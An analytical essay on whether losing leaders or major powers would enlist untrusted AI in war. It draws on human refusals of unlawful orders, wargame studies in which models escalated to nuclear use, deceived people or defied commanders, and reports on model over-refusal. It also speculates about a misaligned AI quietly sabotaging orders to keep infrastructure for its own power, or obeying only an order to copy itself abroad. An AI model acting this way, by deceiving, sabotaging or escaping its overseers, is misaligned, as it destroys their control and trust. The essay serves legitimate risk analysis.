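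Special forces broke into the parliament building through its windows. Park You-soo, one of the parliament's security officers, grabbed two of them and fell to the floor with them. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026), he says they were highly trained but held back their strength. Shortly after 1 a.m., the 190 lawmakers inside voted to end martial law. The troops said they had to wait for orders because nobody on their side had confirmed the vote. Yoon lifted martial law at 4.30 a.m.

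An officer at the command that defends the capital also delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes by withholding clearance to enter the airspace over central Seoul. Some counterintelligence officers sent to the election commission's buildings loitered at convenience stores and rest stops on the way. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed parliament's quick vote to resistance by citizens and the passive way soldiers and police had done their duty.

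Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who led a unit of the capital's defence command, became the best-known refuser. He testified that his commander, Lee Jin-woo, told him to pull lawmakers out, that he asked Lee to reconsider, and that he told the troops still on their way not to cross the Seogang Bridge. He received a medal in 2025. In March 2026, according to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, President Lee Jae Myung praised him as a true soldier and revealed that Cho had declined an early promotion.

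In August 2026 a special prosecutor charged Cho with taking part in the insurrection, reversing an earlier decision to clear him, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that prosecutors accuse him of sending one battalion to parliament at about 11.10 p.m., telling his units minutes later to bring riot batons, and not ordering a withdrawal after he received the instruction at 12.43 a.m. to remove lawmakers. Prosecutors have a witness who says Cho told the troops at the bridge to go in and drag people out. They also have a recorded call in which he promises to "continue the operation", a phrase Cho calls a military courtesy, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. He says he first believed the operation was a surprise counter-terrorism exercise and then gave deliberately passive instructions. No court has decided which version is true. Both could be partly right,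 since an officer may obey until he sees the attempt is failing and then stall.

Courts have punished the people who obeyed, as well as Yoon.

- Yoon received a life sentence for insurrection in February 2026. The court found that he had used troops and police in an unlawful attempt to seize parliament and arrest his opponents, according to Business Standard's *Ex-South Korean President Yoon appeals life sentence for martial law decree*. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports.
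- Five former commanders received between nine and 18 years in September 2026 for sending troops and organising arrest teams, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Cho's commander, Lee Jin-woo, got 15 years.
- The Constitutional Court removed the national police chief in December 2025 for trying to block lawmakers from the chamber, according to Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). It found that he knew the orders were unconstitutional, Newsday reports.
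- Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, received 23 years from a trial court. The journalist Cho Gab-je (2026), in *'A dog fears its master, but…'*, reads the judge's reasoning as making inaction itself a crime.

In April 2026 the Seoul High Court also rejected the view that presidential aides had to carry out an instruction based on false information, holding that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions (The Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). The Supreme Court upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence in that case in July (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026).

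The military did carry out an order in October 2024 to fly drones into North Korea. An appeal court found that the flights were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law, and sentenced Yoon to 23 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A drone crew needs only a routine order and may never learn the flight's purpose, whereas the soldiers at parliament were face to face with the people they had to remove.

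### When people refuse

| Order | Who had to act | What they could expect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy Paris, August 1944 | A trapped garrison | Captivity within days | Mostly ignored |
| Destroy Warsaw, autumn 1944 | SS, police and engineers | Months before the enemy arrived | Carried out |
| Destroy German industry, March 1945 | Officials and factory managers | Occupation within weeks | Mostly blocked |
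| Blow up German bridges, spring 1945 | Army engineers | Execution for failing | Often carried out |
| Burn Kuwait's wells, 1991 | Troops who had laid explosives in advance | Return to Saddam's Iraq | Carried out |
| Clear parliament in Seoul, 2024 | Soldiers among crowds and cameras | Possible trial | Half-hearted, then dropped |

People refuse more readily when they doubt that the leader will be in power tomorrow and when they fear a trial if he is not. The effect of these two conditions depends on whether they have time to stall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer thinks the leader has a chance p of surviving. Refusing openly costs the officer 10 if the leader survives and nothing if he falls. Obeying costs him 4 if the leader falls, because he will go to prison, and nothing otherwise. Stalling costs him 2 if the leader survives and 1 if he falls. The average costs are:

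- refusing: 10p
- obeying: 4(1 − p)
- stalling: 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

If the officer has no time to stall, he refuses only when p, the leader's chance of surviving, is below about 29%. If he can stall, he refuses openly when p is below 11%, stalls when it is between 11% and 60%, and obeys when it is above 60%. Stalling therefore lets him resist a leader who is still more likely than not to survive. If he has almost no reason to fear a trial, and so loses only 0.5 by obeying a leader who then falls, he never stalls and obeys whenever p is above about 5%. The Iraqi troops in Kuwait were in roughly this position, because they were going home to a country Saddam still ruled. Iraq later paid Kuwait billions of dollars in compensation, but no court seems to have tried the men who lit the fires.

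South Korea's courts have made obeying riskier. Unfortunately, charging an officer who obeyed at first and then stalled could discourage stalling. If the penalty for stalling when the leader falls is 3 instead of 1, he stalls only when p is between about 27% and 33%, and obeys above that. These calculations leave out the possibility that the prospect of prosecution may also make people refuse at the start, before they have sent anyone.

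Conscience is the hardest condition to observe, because people who refused for selfish reasons later claim to have acted on principle. It probably mattered in Seoul, where soldiers knew that troops had killed protesters in Gwangju in 1980. But they also knew that a court had sentenced the general responsible, Chun Doo-hwan, to death, though his sentence was later reduced to life imprisonment and he was pardoned. Memory of the killings and fear of prosecution would both have pushed soldiers toward refusing.

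An order to enlist an AI might not trigger any of this. Connecting software to a radar network does not look like a crime, injures nobody that day and breaks no treaty. Engineers may believe they are helping to defend their country, and may be right. They could refuse because they distrust the AI, as Papua New Guinea's soldiers turned on Sandline's men in 1997, but only if they recognised the danger first. A doomsday release would meet even less resistance, since one technician could carry it out by copying a file.

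### An AI in the place of the officer

Once a leader has given an AI control of weapons, it may also replace the people who could have refused his later orders, the danger Forethought describes in its paper on coups. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) explains how this can happen without anyone deciding to remove human control. An AI agent can decide when to ask a person for approval, and even if its software contains rules about when to ask, the language model interprets them. An officer may still have the formal right to refuse, but the AI may never bring him the decision.

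Most of the conditions that lead people to refuse orders do not apply to an AI that carries them out. It has no career to protect and no pension to lose if the government changes. A court cannot imprison it, though it could punish the people who built or used it. Conscience carries over best, because developers can train something like it by teaching a model to decline certain requests.

An AI can execute an order in seconds, which leaves almost no time to stall. Speer needed days of travel and conversation to weaken the decree, and in Seoul 40 minutes of missing paperwork made a difference. The leader can also see an AI's refusal at once, reword the order and try again. If a model refuses 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, there is a 41% chance that it will comply at least once in five attempts.

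Human refusers also relied heavily on deceiving their leaders. Speer presented his sabotage to Hitler as preparation for reconquest, and Cho says he gave deliberately passive instructions. AI developers do not want their models to pretend to obey, because a model that secretly sabotages bad orders could do the same to good ones. A model that always refuses openly is easier to trust, but also easier for a leader to replace.

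### Proposals for an AI that refuses

In 2025 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their idea that designers should build advanced AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people they work for. The argument comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. A human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law, so an employer can't escape responsibility by hiring somebody else to do the harm. An AI agent without such a duty would let the employer escape it.

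It isn't obvious whose law the AI should follow. Hitler's orders overrode every other law in Germany, so an AI that followed German law in March 1945 would have blown up the factories. An AI bound by international law would have had grounds to refuse, but many orders in war are neither clearly lawful nor clearly criminal. The AI would also need accurate information. The troops in Seoul said nobody had confirmed the vote, and a leader who controls what an AI sees could keep it from learning of one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that much existing law depends on human concepts such as intent, and that acts that are harmless when one person does them can become harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale.

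AI companies have already published rules on which orders their models should refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares the model to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It also asks Claude to object openly, without deceiving or sabotaging the people who oversee it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-use models, and says that some models trained for specialised purposes don't fully fit it. OpenAI's Model Spec lists war crimes and persecution among the harms its models should never facilitate.

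Refusing can also help the wrong side. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. A factory manager who asked such a model how to hide machine parts from a demolition squad might be told to comply with the authorities. To avoid this, a model would have to judge which authority is legitimate, and developers may reasonably hesitate to give it that much discretion.

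An army has legitimate reasons to want a system that does not refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test built on military doctrine, counts every refusal of a lawful order as a failure, and finds that ordinary military words such as "engage" can set off a model's safety filters. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly ever refused, while DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories. Such results could help a commander buy a system that understands lawful orders, but they could also help a dictator buy one that simply obeys. A dictator could also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Refusal built into commercial models is therefore a stronger check on a leader who depends on the supplier's service than on one who has his own copy.

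Nor does a model that often refuses necessarily act lawfully when it agrees to help. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios.

| Model | Score for obeying the laws of war | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |

GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but scored lower. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, which suggests that the sensitive subject, rather than the legality of the order, triggered the refusals. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on cheap devices, scored 31.0%, and small models often approved strikes on hospitals without recognising that hospitals are legally protected. A fugitive regime or armed group with few chips would be more likely to rely on a model of that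 size.

### What models do in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary wars. These experiments show whether a model tends towards restraint when its side is losing, but not whether it would disobey a commander, since the model usually plays the leader or advises one.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models each ran countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The 2025 paper reports that simple changes to the set-up greatly reduced this. That is encouraging for a careful army, but a leader who wanted an aggressive adviser could change the set-up to make escalation more likely.

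In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets in breach of the laws of war, at rates between 16.7% and 66.7%.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) shows desperation most clearly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games had no stated deadline. The other 12 ended at a set turn, so a player that was behind could see defeat coming.

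GPT-5.2 changed most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. It lost all its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median highest move per game rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 450 marks the use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign just before the end. This closely resembles gambling for resurrection, though the model had no life or office to lose.

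The games included eight options for making concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. Battlefield nuclear weapons were used in most games, but only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game randomly made some moves more aggressive to simulate accidents.

Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario, because the deadlines came with different stories. Because the exercises had winners and losers, the models may also have treated them as games. But if a leader in trouble consulted an adviser that never suggested conceding, its advice would push him towards the gamble.

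Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a larger and simpler design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied which country the model advised and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

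Some versions of the questions added two sentences, one saying that the country's survival was at stake and the other that a nuclear strike was an option. When the option was a strategic strike, nuclear recommendations rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Since the two sentences always appeared together, we cannot tell which one made the difference. The choice of country mattered more, with an average rate of nuclear threats or use of 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

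All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader looking for approval could often get it by asking again. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the multiple-choice format left out steps such as private talks. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the questions, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

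These experiments give little reason to expect that an AI subordinate would calmly talk a losing leader out of disaster. Sometimes a model may disobey in order to do more harm. Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with models acting as agents in dangerous situations. The survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people, often more so when they were better at reasoning. Xu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes violated their superiors' commands.

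### When a misaligned AI says no

A misaligned AI might refuse a doomsday order for its own reasons. If it wanted to keep running and gain power, it would need electricity, data centres, factories and transport, infrastructure of the kind Hitler ordered his officials to destroy. It could refuse openly or quietly leave the explosives unconnected, much as the Ruhr's managers protected factories they hoped to run after the war. No AI is known to have done this, but it follows from the assumption that the AI has long-term plans.

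Such a refusal would help the population without making the AI safe. The AI might protect power stations yet obey an order to shoot the crowd outside them. The leader and everyone else would also discover that he did not control his own weapons. Observers could not easily tell whether the AI had spared the factories because its training had given it good values or because it expected to use the factories.

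A misaligned AI would also be a poor tool for a leader who wanted to destroy everything, but it might use his help to escape. If he ordered it to wreck the country's industry and copy itself abroad, it could ignore the first order and carry out the second.

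## Weak losers or powerful states that fear decline?

Premise 5 puts most of the risk with losing sides because of their motives. A leader who expects his enemies to kill him has little more to lose if an AI betrays him. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write mainly about the United States and China but mention weaker governments twice. They suggest automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor, who wrote in 2016 that a misaligned AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

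The argument against premise 5 is about means. American and Chinese companies make the strongest models, and major powers own most of the chips and weapons that an AI could use. In the earlier illustration, ten desperate actors produced 0.6 enlistments on average and two great powers produced one, but enlistments can differ in how much power they transfer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each desperate actor would give its AI 750 chips and each great power 100,000. The desperate actors would hand over about 470 chips on average, and the great powers 100,000. Even if all ten desperate actors were certain to enlist an AI, they would hand over only 7,500 chips. The great powers would hand over less than that on average only if each had less than a 4% chance of enlisting one.

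Chips are a crude measure, because a small state may have nuclear weapons. Still, premise 5 depends on great powers being very cautious, and there is a long-standing theory of why they sometimes are not.

### Striking before the balance shifts

In 1987 the political scientist Jack Levy described preventive war as one a state fights now because it expects to become weaker relative to a rising rival and fears what the rival will do later. In pre-emption, by contrast, a state strikes because it expects an attack within days. Dale Copeland went further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. His best-known example is Germany in 1914, whose generals thought Russia would be too strong to beat by about 1917.

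A state that does not face ruin can still have reason to fight if it expects to decline. In the earlier bargaining example, fighting was worth 0.4 to each of two equal sides. Suppose the prize now pays out every year for eleven years, so that fighting now is worth 4.4 to each. If one state's chance of winning will drop to 20% after the first year, its rival will then need to offer it only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year. Even if the rival gave up everything in the first year, peace would be worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 to the declining state, so it fights. If its chance of winning will drop only to 45%, peace could be worth 1 + 10 × 0.36 = 4.6, and the two could avoid war. The danger comes from a large shift in power combined with the rising state's inability to promise restraint, a problem Goldstein also sees in bargains between humans and AI.

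Critics point out that relative decline is common and preventive war is rare. Bismarck compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. In 1984 the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states attack while they have a temporary military advantage, and found that they often don't. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. Other scholars blame wars on dissatisfied rising powers, or think that Copeland's account of the Second World War leaves too little room for Hitler's ideology. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a powerful state might take a terrible risk than at predicting when it will.

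### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and could not end the war there, but it was not losing. In July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States, which had supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and in practice stopped the oil sales. Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined in.

Waiting now weakened Japan in two ways. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the navy's general staff, told Emperor Hirohito at the end of July that oil stocks would last two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war. American shipyards were also building a much larger fleet. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70% of American strength in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

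Nagano doubted that Japan could win. In August a government institute had young officials simulate the war and reported that Japan would lose. Hideki Tojo, then army minister, replied that wars do not go according to plan. In September Nagano compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation that might kill him. Tojo became prime minister in October and warned the following month that Japan would be a third-class nation within two or three years if it did nothing. Japan planned to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, defend a ring of islands and hope that the Americans would tire and Germany would beat Britain. It attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

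This was a knowing gamble, perhaps more clearly than Germany's in 1917, because even the navy's chief did not promise victory. But Japan's leaders were not facing ruin when they took it. Japan could have withdrawn from China, as Washington demanded, and survived as an independent state with its emperor and army. The army refused to give up what it had fought for since 1937, and the previous prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, resigned after failing to persuade Tojo to compromise. Fear of violence at home may have contributed, since officers had murdered several politicians in the 1930s. Hirohito later claimed that a veto would have caused a coup, although after the defeat he had a motive to say so.

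Japan also fits Copeland's 2000 theory imperfectly, because it was much weaker than the United States. In later work he put more weight on trade, arguing that a state becomes dangerous when it expects to lose access to goods it depends on. That version fits Japan better and is also relevant to AI. American limits on advanced chips could make a rival think it must act before its stocks become obsolete. The comparison is loose, since China makes some of its own chips and still obtains some foreign ones, whereas Japan had no comparable source of oil.

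### Russia in autumn 2022

Russia is a strong state that lost ground in Ukraine without using nuclear weapons, the gamble that many people feared. In September 2022 Ukraine retook most of the Kharkiv region within weeks. President Vladimir Putin called up 300,000 reservists, declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and said he would use all available means to defend Russian territory. American officials told the New York Times that senior Russian officers had discussed when they might use a small nuclear weapon, apparently without Putin. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence had at one point put the chance of nuclear use at 50%. In November Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion.

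Russia may have refrained from using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine for several reasons. The United States publicly warned of catastrophic consequences and sent the head of the CIA to repeat the warning to his Russian counterpart. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and Russia needed Chinese trade. A small nuclear weapon would also have achieved little against Ukrainian troops spread over a long front.

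Putin also had other options. He could send more men, bomb Ukraine's power stations and retreat behind the river Dnipro. The retreat from Kherson was orderly, so his army never suffered the collapse that American officials thought most likely to trigger nuclear use. He controlled the police and the media and did not seem close to losing power. He may also never have intended to use nuclear weapons. Nobody outside his circle can say which of these mattered most, but together they suggest that a major power can lose a campaign without its leader facing ruin. They are weaker evidence of what he would have done if Ukrainian troops had cut off his army or rivals in Moscow had moved against him.

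Since a government could hide an enlisted AI much more easily than a nuclear explosion, Russia's restraint is weak evidence about enlisting one.

### A laggard that cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), formally models the choice between waiting and using a dangerous technology now. In the model, two states race for the military or political advantage of using a technology first.

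1. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. After each round it has a fixed chance of rising by one level.
2. In each round both states decide whether to wait or to use the technology, and how capable a version to use. Neither can use a version above its own level of knowledge.
3. More capable versions are more likely to win the race. The chance of disaster depends on how far a state stretches its knowledge. It is δ₀ if the state uses the most capable version it can, and a smaller δ₁ if it holds back by one level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.
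4. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e. A disaster costs both states −1. The number e, which measures enmity, lies between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A laggard at level 1 cannot hold back, because its only usable version is the most capable one it knows how to build. Every attempt therefore carries the higher risk δ₀. A simplified calculation shows when it will try anyway. Let f be the chance that its attempt settles the race, by victory or by disaster, and suppose that the leader will otherwise certainly win. Waiting is worth −e to the laggard. Trying is worth −δ₀ − (1 − f)e, because a failed attempt leaves the leader to win. The laggard gains by trying if

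e × f > δ₀

With δ₀ at 10%, e at 0.4 and f at 0.5, the product of e and f is 0.20 and the laggard gambles. If it is so far behind that f is 0.2, the product is 0.08 and it waits. It also waits if f is 0.5 but e is only 0.15. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, e is 0.3 and f is 0.5, so the highest acceptable risk is 15% under the simplified rule and about 17% under their full model, which allows for later rounds.

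A laggard that catches up to level 2 can use a version of the same capability at the lower risk δ₁, so it no longer has to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues prove that a close race is safer than an unequal one when e × f is above a threshold, provided δ₁ is low, δ₀ is moderate and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. Below the threshold, a distant laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. If e × f is below twice δ₁, both states wait until they have mastered the technology.

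This product of motive and means can use k from the earlier model of enlistment, which measured how much worse betrayal would be than defeat. On the scale used here, e = 1/(1 + k). A leader who expects execution, with k at 0.1, has an e of about 0.91. One who could retire safely, with k at 1, has 0.5, and a citizen with k at 10 has 0.09. Desperate leaders are therefore the most extreme rivals in the model. An armed group on the run may have an e of 0.91 and still be harmless, because its f is close to zero. A besieged government with aircraft and radios might have a fairly high f in its own small war, though not in a race between great powers.

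Making the technology somewhat safer can make matters worse. In the example with e at 0.3, both states use the riskiest version available if its chance of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 17% the laggard is willing to wait, and above about 20% the leader is too. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 22% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use a version they had been avoiding. In the same way, a government that refuses to enlist an AI it considers wild might accept one that seems only slightly unreliable.

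The leader in the race may also hurry, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues liken this to preventive attack. But their model treats a state as one person and leaves out whether its ruler will survive defeat. It also fixes the speed of research and looks at the safest outcome when several are possible. The 2026 race experiment gave only weak evidence that falling behind makes players reckless, so the laggard's recklessness remains a theoretical result.

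### How other race models differ

In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the danger comes from the winner. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can raise its score by skimping on safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, the team with the highest score wins, and if its AI causes a disaster, every team gets nothing. More teams and more enmity raise the risk, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. A losing team does harm only by pushing the winner to be careless, whereas the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can cause the disaster itself.

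Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model races in which losers as well as winners can affect safety. They find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's conduct matters more to safety relative to the winner's. That supports premise 5 only if losers' AI systems can do widespread harm.

The two studies also disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risk the more they know about one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. This exception applies to a great power that believes AI will bring total dominance, even if the belief is false.

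### Fear of second place

Much current writing on AI rivalry assumes that major powers might accept a large risk of losing control of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could tolerate a 10% or higher chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million.

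*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates the problem using a state that is ahead. Suppose the United States is about to build an AI that could overwhelm any army and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about the country's survival would then build the AI. Neither state is losing or near ruin, yet the United States takes a risk as high as that of many desperate gambles.

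*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that in such a race the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, because both sides suffer it whoever deploys first. This holds only if the rival will deploy anyway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high risk of disaster rules out endless racing, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

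Katzke and Futerman think mutual restraint is possible because each side would prefer it. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Following their explanation of the example, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so it should hold back if p is above one in nine. This result depends heavily on the chosen payoffs. If racing alone were worth 12, the state would race whatever it expected the other to do. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects as a description of the situation. Much of the dispute is about how attractive a lone victory would be once governments count the chances of war and of losing control.

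The state in second place could also attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which runners-up regularly turned to military force. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking dominance through AI, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. They acknowledge that deterrence works less well if rogue regimes acquire many chips.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage or preventive war over AI is likely soon, because policymakers may dismiss extremely powerful AI as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a state might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Washington did over Cuba in 1962, if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI capability is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides could misjudge who is ahead.

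They also see little sign that China is racing to build superintelligence, and note that Washington has allowed some advanced chip sales to China. If Chinese leaders do not think they are losing a decisive race, they lack the fear that drove Japan. That could change if American officials keep insisting there is a race. Open models lag by only a few months, which may also make a close contest seem winnable. *The IAEA Solution* describes one way to reduce the pressure, in which the leader shares technical knowledge and the laggard gives up one kind of risky technology in return.

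### Motive and means together

The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and models, not measurements. "Motive" refers to a side's willingness to risk betrayal by an AI, and "means" refers to both the AI and the force the AI could control.

| Actor | Motive | Means | Overall danger | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besieged weak state | High | Low | Moderate | Its leader may expect death, but it has few chips and a shrinking army |
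| Armed group | Mixed | Very low | Low | It can download a model but has little to connect it to, and it fears infiltration |
| Plotters inside a major power | High once they are failing | Low, unless AI already runs the weapons | Moderate | They have hours, and depend on what the army installed earlier |
| Major power losing a war | Moderate, high if its leaders expect punishment | High | Highest | It combines fear with an arsenal, and has months to act |
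| Major power falling behind in AI | Moderate | High | High | It has years to act and strong reasons to cut corners, but can also wait |

The worst single case is a major power losing a war, but it is rare. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan without their leaders expecting death or prison. The clearest example here is Imperial Germany, whose rulers feared revolution and still had a powerful weapon to gamble with. Falling behind in AI is much more common, since some country is always second, and it can last for years.

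Premise 5 is therefore probably wrong about where most of the danger lies. Even a small chance that a major power enlists an untrusted AI can outweigh the danger from many weak losers, and Japan shows that fear of decline can lead a state to gamble knowingly before it starts losing. Major powers are cautious, but not uniformly. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, it showed that a leading company can hold back a model it distrusts, but the company stood to lose a product launch, a much smaller loss than a war.

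The premise that losing sides would go first is more plausible if it is about who would enlist an AI while seriously doubting its loyalty. A major power in a hurry will often convince itself that its engineers have made the system safe, so it would be making a mistake rather than knowingly gambling. A besieged leader with a stolen or downloaded model has nobody to reassure him. He might go first, but he would have only a few hundred chips and be fighting a local war, while the larger danger builds in countries that are not yet losing.

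## Exile, amnesty and other ways out

Even if most of the danger lies with major powers, offering a way out could reduce the part that comes from leaders facing ruin. We can estimate by how much by changing one number in the earlier model of enlistment. Suppose defeat ends in exile, worth 0.6 to the leader, instead of execution, worth 0. Keeping power is still worth 1 and betrayal −0.1. He has a 5% chance of keeping power without the AI and a 25% chance with it, and c is the chance that the AI betrays him.

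- carrying on: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62
- enlisting the AI: 0.25 + (0.75 − c) × 0.6 − 0.1c = 0.70 − 0.7c

A losing leader who could otherwise retire comfortably enlists the AI only if the chance of betrayal, c, is below about 11%, because he would lose that retirement if the AI betrayed him. If he expected execution, he would accept any chance of betrayal.

This assumes he believes the offer. The table shows what happens when he doubts it and his enemies would execute him if the host broke its promise.

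| Chance he gives the promise | Accepts a chance of betrayal, if the offer stays open | Leaves at once, if the offer expires today |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 11% | Yes |
| 50% | below 35% | Yes |
| 25% | below 68% | No |
| 0% | of any size | No |

An offer of exile that stays open lets the leader fight first and flee later, which with these numbers is slightly better for him (0.62 against 0.60). If the offer has a deadline, refusing it means fighting on with the AI, which is worth at most 0.25 to him, so he leaves if he thinks the host will probably keep its word.

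### How prosecution changed the choice

Until the late 1990s, even rulers responsible for mass killing could usually retire abroad. Idi Amin settled in Saudi Arabia after his fall in 1979, and in 1986 the United States flew Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines to Hawaii. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London. It was the first time a state had arrested another country's former leader for international crimes.

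The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric uses that arrest to test whether the fear of prosecution keeps leaders from leaving. Before 1998, leaders who had presided over atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then they have been about six times less likely to do so, according to Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*

*The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric, 2014), an early draft of the study, treats each leader in each year as one observation, with 5,257 observations from 1960 to 1997 and 2,224 from 1998 to 2010. A leader counts as culpable from the year his government begins a campaign that kills at least 1,000 noncombatants. The analysis controls for the intensity of any civil war, attempts to overthrow the government, closeness to the West and whether the country was a democracy. Culpability had no detectable effect on the odds of exile in the earlier period,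 but cut them to about an eighth in the later one. That estimate is imprecise because few rulers go into exile in any year, and within its margin of error the true reduction could be as small as a third.

The draft also examines how long civil wars lasted. Among 94 pairs of governments and rebel groups that began fighting between 1998 and 2010, those with a culpable leader stopped fighting at about half the rate of the others. Among 268 earlier pairs, there was no clear difference. Krcmaric concludes that leaders who have lost a safe exit are more willing to gamble for resurrection.

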